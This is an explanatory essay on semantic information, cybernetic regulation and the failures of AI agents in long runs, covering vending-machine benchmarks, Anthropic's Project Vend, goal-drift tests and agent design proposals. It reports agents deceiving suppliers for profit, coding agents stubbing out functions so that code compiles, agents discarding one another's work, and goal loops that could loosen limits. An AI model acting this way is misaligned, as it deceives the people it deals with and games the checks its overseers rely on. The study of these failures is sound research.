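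Suppose an animal's food is in one of two places with equal probability, and the animal knows which. It survives with probability 0.9 if it goes to the right place first and 0.3 if it doesn't. Scrambling its knowledge sends it to the wrong place half the time, which lowers its chance of survival to 0.6. The difference, 0.3, is the viability value of what it knows. The value would be negative for a mutant that reliably went to the wrong place, because scrambling its knowledge would raise its chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.6.

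In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's version of the example, the animal has another 1,000 bits of information that don't affect its survival. Scrambling everything would show only that some of the 1,001 bits matter. They therefore also consider partial scramblings, which make the system unable to distinguish certain states of the environment. They look for the one that destroys the most information without reducing viability, and call the information that remains, here one bit, semantic information.

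The test gives sensible results for very different systems. Rocks and hurricanes persist without using information about where they are, so moving rocks between fields hardly affects whether they crumble within a year, and moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean hardly affects whether it lasts another hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if someone moves it to another forest.

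Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed, burns fuel and dies when the fuel runs out. It can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a smaller distance r. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in that direction until it collects something. They added noise to the forager's sense of direction and measured viability by its expected lifetime, with 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

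If the noise spreads the forager's heading evenly over a fraction q of the full circle, each detection gives it log₂(1/q) bits about the direction of the food. As q rose from zero, the forager's lifetime hardly changed until q reached a threshold, then began to fall sharply. The threshold follows from geometry. A forager heading at an angle θ from food at distance R passes within R sin θ of it, so it can miss only if R sin θ is greater than r. If r is half of R, the forager can be wrong by up to 30° in either direction and still collect the food. That range is one-sixth of the circle, so it needs about 2.6 bits. If r is a tenth of R, it needs about 5 bits. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how quickly it burns fuel, and it was the same for four ways of searching.

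Beyond the threshold, extra precision still saves the forager a tiny detour, so on a strict reading of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, every further bit would count as semantic. Sowinski and colleagues avoid this by looking for the point where the curve bends, which is more useful but still requires some judgement about how small a loss to ignore. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) found a similar pattern in a simulated bacterium that swims towards food. Reducing its sensing ability from the best of ten levels to the fifth-lowest lowered its viability only marginally, but the bacterium did much worse below that level.

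Such results depend on several choices by the researcher. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy as their measure of viability, because nobody can list the states in which even a bacterium is alive. They acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still not be viable, and that a researcher also has to choose the system's boundary, the starting conditions and the period. Measured over an hour, for example, a bird's memory of its winter stores would have almost no value. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which applies the approach to a model of life on a planet, notes that practical use requires simplified measures of viability and ways to reduce the number of variables. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) proposes an alternative that doesn't center on survival.

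The starting conditions matter most if the environment may change. Sowinski and colleagues' model contains no predators, so a forager could lose all ability to detect them and survive just as well. Likewise, the 1,000 "meaningless" bits might include the way to a second water source, which has no value until the first one dries up. Scrambling tests can identify information that a system doesn't need under the modeled conditions. A designer who then removed it to save resources would be taking the risk that those conditions might change, like the baker who drops her second supplier.

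## How AI agents fail and hold up over long runs (2025–2026)

A language model can write to a supplier, set a price or fix a line of code. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether an AI agent's actions still serve the task and agree with the facts after thousands of such steps. The theory of regulation gives four things to check when an agent fails: whether it had a suitable response, a signal of the error, an accurate record of its own state, and a stable goal. The researchers didn't sort their results this way, so the diagnoses in this section are interpretations.

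### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business tasks. An agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders by email, and instructs a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word). The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens at a time, but it can keep notes.

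Each model ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907, compared with $844 for one person who did the task for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended. These models and their scores are now out of date, but the records of the runs can still be used to study how such failures develop.

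Most failures began when the agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the date the supplier had estimated, although they could arrive later that day. It told the second agent to stock them, and the second agent reported an error. A person would have waited or checked the inventory again. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked once, before the goods came, and then emailed the supplier every day with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime.

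These agents had a suitable response, which was to check the inventory in one action, and they received a signal of the error. But their record of their own state was wrong because they had treated an expected delivery as a completed one. Sonnet also had the acceptable set wrong. It treated ten days without sales as the end of the business, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. When a homeostat's setting fails, it moves to another one, but Haiku kept the same response and only made the wording of its emails stronger.

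Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run but recovered more than 800 messages later. It reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for much of that time, noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to restock, and had the machine filled.

In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Each time, the scaffold sent the same reminder to continue by using its tools. The reminder showed that no tool had run but not why, so the missing requirement was probably an informative error signal. A message naming the formatting mistake might have ended the loop, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test this.

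### Whether a full context window causes the collapse

An obvious suspect is the context window. Once an agent's 30,000 tokens are full, its oldest messages begin to drop out. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which this happened with the average day on which sales stopped:

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
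| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and according to the abstract, the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. But with nine models, one outlier can change the result, and removing Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81. Five of the nine models also stopped selling within about two weeks after their memory filled. And a correlation between averages can't show what happened within a single run.

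Other results are better evidence that a full window isn't the whole explanation. Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its own had filled. GPT-4o mini performed worse with a larger memory. The data do support the narrower claim in the body of the paper, that growing input length can't be the sole cause. Storing notes wasn't enough either, since Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never retrieved one.

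### The scores in 2026

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year and scores the agent on its money balance at the end. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The early-2026 figures in this table come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the later ones from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

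| Model | When reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Early 2026 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | Early 2026 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

The best models also seem to have stopped collapsing. The leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports each model's average over five runs with a margin, such as $15,515 ± $1,074 for GPT-6 Astra. If one of the five runs ended at zero, the margin would be at least 25% of the average, even if it showed only the standard error. The margins for the top five models are between 7% and 19%, so probably none of their runs ended near zero. Better models therefore account for much of the improvement on this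 kind of task, although the new test differs from the old one, so the scores can't be compared directly.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but this could be chance, since the margin of error on Opus 5's average is $2,094. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Since the best agents now last the year, most of the remaining gap probably comes from business judgement.

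All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. The agents stayed coherent and steadily pursued money, which was all the score counted. If success is supposed to require honesty, the set of acceptable outcomes was too wide.

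Agents remain inconsistent on ordinary tasks. ShellBench tests them on personal errands that involve emails, calendars, outdated information and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half the tasks. The choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, but the scaffold mattered more for the stronger models. Astra outperformed Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and did worse in another.

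### Project Vend: a shop with real customers

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money.

Some losses occurred because the agent kept poor track of the shop's own affairs. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, so it sold some below cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It had the information and could have placed the order, so the missing requirement was probably a stable pursuit of profit.

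The discounts are the clearest example of an unstable goal. The agent offered employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had received the error signal and found a suitable response, but didn't stick to it. Anthropic suspects the model's training to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

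The strangest failure began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and recorded a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as a joke. The meeting had never taken place, but the agent returned to normal after recording it. Anthropic didn't know what had triggered the episode.

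For phase two, Anthropic ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and better web search. It also prompted the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the required checks were among the changes that helped most.

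The model, tools and instructions all changed, so the results don't show how much a better model alone would have achieved. The environment also became easier, because the employees got tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

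The remaining failures mostly involved situations that the procedures didn't cover. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to supply onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them about the American law that has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee also persuaded the shop agent, without evidence, that a vote had gone his way, and it then announced another employee as the real chief executive. The agents lacked a suitable response, such as checking the law or asking who had the authority to decide, and more accurate stock records would not have given them one.

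Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had concluded that none of the company's deployed agents had made a meaningful profit, even though company staff regularly stepped in.

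In a later project, AI agents invent and run their own real businesses. Eight of the businesses listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, but these results are much less impressive than the simulated balances.

### Keeping the goal

Goal drift is hard to isolate in a shop, where a bad decision may also come from poor records or poor judgement. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested for it in simulated stock trading (*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, then exposed it to competing goals or had it pursue another goal for a while as a means to an end. They measured drift by comparing the agent's choices with a neutral baseline.

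Every agent drifted from its goal more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and when someone applied pressure. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Further tests suggested that drift occurred partly because agents became more likely to continue patterns in their context window as the text there grew longer. An accurate record of past actions can therefore undermine a goal. If an agent has bought shares for profit 50 times as a temporary measure, that record may influence its next purchase more than an instruction at the start.

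*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and found that they mostly kept to their goals, even under pressure. But many of them drifted when they started partway through a run, with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Newer models can therefore still pick up drift from a bad record, which matters whenever one agent takes over from another or reads old notes.

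The BioBlue tests by Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) come closest to Ashby's idea of regulation, because the models had to keep quantities within a range rather than maximize them. A model might have to keep an internal level near a target, much as an animal has to eat enough but not too much. The models often did this correctly for a while, then began to increase a quantity without limit or pursue one objective and neglect the others. Some runs succeeded to the end, but models that started to fail in these ways usually didn't recover.

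The models could see the quantities at every step and had already shown that they could respond correctly, so they most likely lacked a stable goal. Vending-Bench 2 scores don't measure whether the models of late 2026 have overcome this problem. More money always counts as better there, so an agent could earn $15,000 and still be unable to stop when it has enough.

### What a time horizon measures

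METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks by how long they take human experts. It then fits a curve to an agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is one half. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for models such as o3 and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, both of which matter for coherence.

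The tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Lower measurements are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in the human times could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

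A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person when they succeed. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Horizons also differ by field. For tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

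A 50% success rate is also a low standard for survival. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake it can't recover from, its chance of getting through a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. To have a 90% chance of getting through the year, its daily risk has to be below about 0.03%. An agent that can recover from its mistakes can make many more of them and still survive.

Recent agents don't always try another approach when the first one fails. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two hours to make a language model run faster without losing much accuracy. They produced no passing result in 63 of 180 runs. In most of those, they committed to one type of server software and never seriously revisited an earlier choice. They kept adjusting within an arrangement that wasn't working, like a regulator without the homeostat's slow loop.

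### Eleven days of rewriting Bun

In a much more successful long run in May 2026, Claude converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, with no tests skipped or deleted. He put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers would have needed a year.

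Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Anthropic's Claude Code when the latest official Bun release was 1.3.14. This is outside evidence for Sumner's claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version, but not for his estimate of the time saved.

The agents first wrote a guide to the translation and a table of how long each piece of memory had to last, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests, and within two days of the first run on the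 project's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the process when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. Empty functions compile, so the compiler didn't catch this. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

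The tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 faults that the new version introduced, all since corrected. In one case, the code that updated a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so the update ran in the developers' version but not in the one that users received. Like any regulator, the agents could correct only the differences that their tests, reviewers and supervisor could detect.

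All four requirements were in place for most of this project. The old program fixed the goal, the compiler and tests reported errors, the files recorded the state of the work, and the agents could write the necessary code. No single agent had to remain coherent for 11 days, because each worked on a limited piece. The reviewers used the same model as the agents they checked but, unlike the shop's chief executive, they helped, perhaps because they saw only the code and were told to find faults. But Sumner had no comparison run without reviewers, tests or his own supervision, so we can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

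### Changing the conditions during a run

The Bun agents had an unusually stable target, because the old program behaved the same way throughout. The original Vending-Bench varies more, since sales depend on the day of the week, the month and the weather. But these effects follow fixed rules that an agent can learn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, noticed that sales rose at weekends.

Vending-Bench 2 adds less predictable events, such as failed deliveries, and in its Arena version rival agents can change their prices. But its main result is a single balance at the end of the year, which does not separate skill at ordinary trading from the ability to adjust. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, also argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Project Vend's conditions did change as it added sites in New York and London, but Anthropic was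 changing the agent at the same time.

None of these studies isolates how well an agent adapts to a changed environment. Researchers could test this by making a lasting change halfway through the year, such as closing the main supplier or doubling the daily fee, and comparing the results with runs in which nothing changed. They could measure how long the agent took to detect the change, how much money it lost before it adjusted, and whether it still had the means to recover. They could also compare agents that had spent the first six months keeping a second supplier with agents that had put everything into current sales.

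## AI agent designs taken from cybernetics (2025–2026)

Since 2025 a few researchers and developers have borrowed from Ashby and Beer to design AI agents that last longer. Most of these proposals include no experiments, so the case for them depends largely on whether they follow from the theory they cite.

### Six laws and six principles

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers have built agents by trial and error and that cybernetics can supply the missing science. They derive one principle for agents from each of six classical ideas and call the result Agent Cybernetics.

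| Classical idea | Principle for agents | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Use the result of each action in choosing the next | After a failed test, write a diagnosis before editing the code again |
| Requisite variety | Match the variety of the environment | Add tools, and ways of combining them |
| Homeostasis and ultrastability | Hold the goal steady, and revise it if it keeps failing | Repeat the goal every 20 to 50 steps |
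| The black box, known only from its inputs and outputs | Treat prior knowledge as a hypothesis | Run harmless read-only commands before changing anything |
| Second-order cybernetics, in which the observer is part of the system | Monitor one's own reasoning | Count repeated actions to detect a loop |
| Channel capacity | Keep the context window free of clutter | Replace a long error log with a note of the cause and the attempted repair |

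Wang and colleagues consider self-monitoring the easiest and most valuable addition, since a scaffold can count repeated actions without any change to the model. Such a count would have detected the o3-mini agent that kept typing the names of its tools as text, but it would not have given the agent an alternative. The work is a position paper with no experiments, so the ranking is a sensible guess.

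The formula behind the sixth principle is wrong as written. Limited channel capacity sets a lower limit on the entropy of the outcomes, but Wang and colleagues apply that limit to the entropy of the agent's decisions. An agent that always restarts the server has zero decision entropy in any environment. A good regulator usually needs varied decisions to keep its outcomes constant. Shortening the logs may still be good advice, but the formula doesn't support it.

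### A slow loop that moves the limits

The third principle uses two loops. The fast loop keeps the agent's work within a region around its goal by repeating the instructions and checking progress. If the agent still keeps leaving that region, the slow loop revises the region. Wang and colleagues attribute this arrangement to Ashby.

Ashby's slow loop changed the homeostat's switches but not the magnets' 45° limit. If it had instead raised the limit to 60°, a magnet stuck at 50° would have counted as healthy, the relay would have opened, and the faulty setting would have stayed in place. Similarly, an agent that can't get a website's error rate below 5% could appear to succeed by raising the limit from 1% to 5%.

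An agent's goal sometimes needs revising, because the person who set it may have changed their mind. But repeated failure doesn't show whether the goal is out of date or the method is bad, and these call for different responses. To tell which is the problem, the agent needs more information, usually from the person who set the goal.

Wang and colleagues partly allow for this. Their slow loop can divide the goal into new sub-goals, which changes only the method, or it can ask a person. For research agents, they require evidence and explicit confirmation before a new question replaces the old one. For coding agents, however, they present reformulating the goal as an alternative to asking a person. It would be safer to use Ashby's version of the slow loop only to change methods and to leave changes of goal to people.

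### Counting states that make no difference

For an agent to complete its tasks reliably, Wang and colleagues require

min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W),

where V(O) is the variety of its outputs, V(I) that of the internal states it can distinguish, and V(W) that of its environment. The condition rightly covers telling faults apart as well as responding to them, but V(W) counts every state of the environment, including those that don't affect the outcome.

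Suppose 64 different faults can stop a website, and each of four responses fixes a different 16 of them: restarting the site, going back to the previous version, adding a server, and freeing disk space. The condition above requires 6 bits of outputs, or 64 responses, and 6 bits of internal states. Ashby's law with buffering requires only four responses, or 2 bits, because each gives the same good outcome for 16 faults (K = 4 bits). The other 60 responses are unnecessary. The agent also needs to distinguish only four classes of fault.

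Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety). The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent that sent its supplier increasingly harsh emails could have checked its inventory at any time. Giving it another tool would have increased its intrinsic variety but probably wouldn't have changed the emails.

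### Strix and Lumen

In *Viable Systems* (January 2026), the developer Tim Kellogg described two agents in terms of Beer's five systems. Strix runs experiments on other language models while Kellogg sleeps, and Lumen completes software projects at his workplace.

In both agents, System 1 consists of tool calls. For System 2, Kellogg keeps their memory files under version control so he can see and undo changes. A lock stops two processes from altering Strix's memory at once, while Lumen puts new work in a queue. For System 3, each agent keeps a list of its top three priorities, Strix wakes every two hours, and a subscription caps its costs. System 4 takes in outside information such as news and messages. System 5 is a set of files describing the agent's identity and values.

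Kellogg reports that such agents can work for days on hard problems, and that Lumen was very active but not useful or autonomous until he gave it values. He may be right, but he gives no success rates and made no comparison, such as running Lumen on the same projects with the values file replaced by neutral text of the same length. He built Strix before he had heard of Beer's model, so the model didn't guide its original design.

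Kellogg's version of Beer's alarm channel is a file in which the agent Strix records its "wins", such as an experiment that went well or a popular post. The scaffold shows Strix the past week's entries. Strix decides what to enter, so if it misunderstood its purpose, it could still record a win every day. A separate agent does check Strix's messages for bad habits, such as asking idle questions to prolong a conversation. Kellogg admits he has had difficulty developing these signals.

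*VSM*, a set of notes by Strix from Strix Research, recommends a cycle to counter repetitive behaviour. The agent saves the result of a finished task, clears its context window, reads back only the relevant notes and continues. This fits the finding that agents drift partly by copying patterns in their own context, but the notes include no data. Strix Research's main page lists the finding that some model families stayed stable while others collapsed into repetition, whatever the scaffold, which suggests that stability depends more on the model than on the architecture around it.

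### Moving a target inside fixed limits

Physiologists use the term allostasis for regulation that shifts its own targets to suit expected conditions, as when the heart speeds up before a race. The limits of survival don't shift with the targets. A runner's target heart rate may rise from 60 beats a minute to 150, but the rate that would kill the runner stays the same.

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, tested the idea on simulated animals that need food and company. Each run had six animals with the same kind of regulation and lasted up to 30,000 steps. An animal died when its energy reached zero. There were three kinds of regulation:

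- Homeostatic animals always aimed for an energy level of 0.7.
- Allostatic animals had a stress signal that rose when their needs went unmet and they saw little food or company. Their energy target moved the opposite way, twice as far, within a range of 0.5 to 1. If stress rose by 0.05, for example, the target fell from 0.7 to 0.6. It drifted back once stress levelled off.
- Social allostatic animals also had a signal that rose when they groomed one another. It made them pay less attention to rank and changed how much stress it took to make them aggressive.

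Khan put each kind in three worlds. One always had four pieces of food, one went gradually from four to one and back, and one switched abruptly between four and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each combination 24 times, for 216 runs in all.

On average, allostatic animals lived 13% longer than homeostatic ones, and social allostatic animals lived 19% longer than allostatic ones and 29% longer than homeostatic ones. Gains of 13% and then 19% would compound to about 34%, so the percentages probably don't all use the shorter lifespan as their base. The 13% difference is the least certain, with an interval from 0.3% to 26%. The gaps widened as the food supply became more variable.

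Khan also found that the social animals stayed closer to their targets, but this measure favours any animal that can move its target towards its current state. An animal at 0.5 is 0.2 away from a target of 0.7, and it can halve that distance without eating by lowering its target to 0.6. Lifespan doesn't have this problem, because the zero-energy limit was the same for every animal.

The experiment tests movable targets better than it tests anticipation. Stress depended on what an animal lacked and saw at that moment, so it couldn't rise before the food began to disappear. It's also unclear why a lower target helped. Perhaps animals that aimed for less energy left more food for the others. If so, an allostatic animal might do worse among homeostatic neighbours. Khan acknowledges that adaptation has no drawbacks in the model, although it causes wear in real bodies.

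### What the scaffold has to know

*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) applies viability theory to the part of the scaffold that decides whether and how to carry out an action the model has proposed. If the scaffold can't distinguish two situations, it needs an action that is safe in both. Suppose a service has two databases, only one of which is current, and an agent proposes to save an order. If the scaffold can't determine which database is current, it can't safely write to either. It can only wait, which is safe but means the order is never saved.

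The paper also proves that a scaffold may need to remember what the agent was doing. For example, suppose that publishing a page is safe only when a site is open, and rebuilding the database is safe only when it is closed for maintenance. One agent has been told to publish and only proposes publishing, another has been told to rebuild and only proposes rebuilding, and the scaffold can only accept what the agent proposes. If the scaffold records the agent's instructions, it can guarantee that the publishing agent will do no harm on an open site. If it records only whether the site is open, it can't guarantee safety in either state, because the agent might propose the harmful action.

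Zhong and Zhu then tested a language model with a complete scaffold and with three versions that each lacked one thing. Each version ran 450 episodes. In 428 of them, the model's proposals stayed within the set that the theory assumed, with these results:

| Scaffold | Broke a safety rule | Finished the task | Finished, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No readings of the system's state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
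| Fewer permitted actions | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| No check on the effects of actions | 0 | 410 | Not possible |

The results match the theory's predictions, although Zhong and Zhu designed the tasks to contain these obstacles. An agent without readings stayed safe by doing nothing, which would have counted as a success in a test of safety alone. An agent without a check on effects received the same acknowledgement whether or not its action had worked. It couldn't safely retry, because that might do the job twice, or safely move on.

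The guarantee doesn't cover the other 22 episodes, nearly 5% of the total. Over a month, that could mean many unprotected actions.

### Disrupting a simulated factory

In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, Kant (2025) proposes a test for the competition between Beer's System 3 and System 4. In the computer game *Factorio*, players mine ore, build machines and connect them into an automated factory. Machines and furnaces correspond to System 1, conveyor belts to System 2, balancing production to System 3, research and expansion to System 4, and the choice of mission to System 5.

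An evaluator, a person or another AI, would interrupt supplies or cut the power while the agent ran its factory. The game would continue in real time while the agent planned, so planning would use up time in the game. Kant argues that a system should build up variety before conditions change and reduce it afterwards, because spare capacity takes resources to maintain.

The proposal contains no results. Kant suggests "science per minute" as a summary score, the rate at which the factory makes the items needed for research. Beginners reach up to about 30, and advanced players reach 200 to 1,000 or more. A single score like this has the same weakness as the final balance in Vending-Bench 2. A better measure would be the output lost after each disruption, compared with an identical, undisrupted factory.

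### Keeping an ordering site running for a month

Suppose a bakery takes orders through a website, and an AI agent has to keep the site running for 30 days on a budget of £900. The figures in this design are invented to show which questions the theory can answer.

The site has five essential variables. No more than 1% of orders may fail in any hour, no confirmed order may disappear, no outsider may read customers' data, the disk must not fill up, and the money must last until day 30.

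As with the braking vehicle, the threshold for an alarm should depend on how fast the limit is approaching. If freeing disk space takes up to six hours, the agent must start while

free space > rate of filling × 6 hours.

When the disk fills at the usual 2 GB a day, half a gigabyte of free space gives the agent the six hours it needs. If a faulty program starts writing 5 GB an hour, the agent needs 30 GB. A fixed alarm at 10 GB would go off far too early at the usual rate and four hours too late with the faulty program.

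The agent may change its targets within these limits. For example, it can raise the site's spare capacity from 20% to 50% before a holiday weekend, while the limit of 1% failed orders stays the same.

| Class of fault | Sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The site doesn't answer | Restart it |
| Bad update | Errors rise after a change | Go back to the previous version |
| Overload | Slow replies and heavy traffic | Add a server |
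| Full disk | Free space is falling too fast | Move old logs elsewhere |
| Payment failure | Only payments fail | Accept orders and collect payment later |
| Damaged data | Orders and totals disagree | Stop changes to the data and call a person |
| Anything else | No other sign fits | Stop taking orders and call a person |

After each repair, the agent places a test order and confirms that it has reached the database, because a restart can be reported as successful while customers still can't order. For the last two responses, the bakery needs a safe way to wait. If a person may take eight hours to reply, the bakery has to be able to manage that long without the site. It prints the next day's orders at 8 p.m. so that a failure at midnight doesn't stop the bakers at 4 a.m.

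### Dividing the £900

Some changes set off no alarm at first. The payment company may raise its fee, or a hotel may start sending orders in a format that the site misreads. The agent has to look for these changes, and every search costs money that it could have spent on repairs.

Suppose a search costs c, such changes occur every τ days on average, and each day that one goes unnoticed costs L. If the agent searches every T days, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so the daily cost is

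c/T + LT/(2τ).

The total daily cost is lowest when T = √(2cτ/L). With c = £2, τ = 10 days and L = £40, the agent should search once a day. The searches then cost £2 a day, and the remaining delays cost another £2 a day. If changes came every 40 days, the agent should search every two days.

Nobody will know τ exactly, but a moderate error does little harm. If changes are four times as rare as the designer thought, the total loss from searching daily is only 25% higher than with the best schedule. The formula assumes that a search finds whatever has changed and that the damage doesn't grow with time.

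The agent spends £60 of the £900 on daily searches. It spends another £40 on four rehearsals, such as restoring the site from a backup, so that its rarely used responses still work when it needs them. It reserves £200 for one major repair, which leaves £600 for ordinary maintenance.

### When to change methods

Suppose a restart that suits the fault still fails 10% of the time by chance. Two such failures in a row would happen 1% of the time, or about once every two months at 50 repairs a month, and three would happen 0.1% of the time. If an unnecessary investigation costs £5 and each useless restart keeps the site down for ten minutes, it is reasonable to stop restarting after two failures. Wang and colleagues have a similar rule, triggered when the same requirement fails at m checkpoints in a row, but they don't say how to choose m. This calculation is one way, although it assumes that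 chance failures are independent.

After two failures, the agent stops using that repair and tries others on a copy of the site. It also changes its methods before any failure if it has reliable warning, such as the payment company's announcement that it will switch off its old interface on the 20th.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes how an artificial agent could respond to its own worsening condition by either taking fewer risks or exploring more. Here the choice can depend on whether repairs are working. An agent that is short of money but whose repairs succeed should stick to them. If they keep failing, caution only slows the loss of the remaining money, and the agent should search for another method on the copy before the money runs out.

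### Notes, tools or weights

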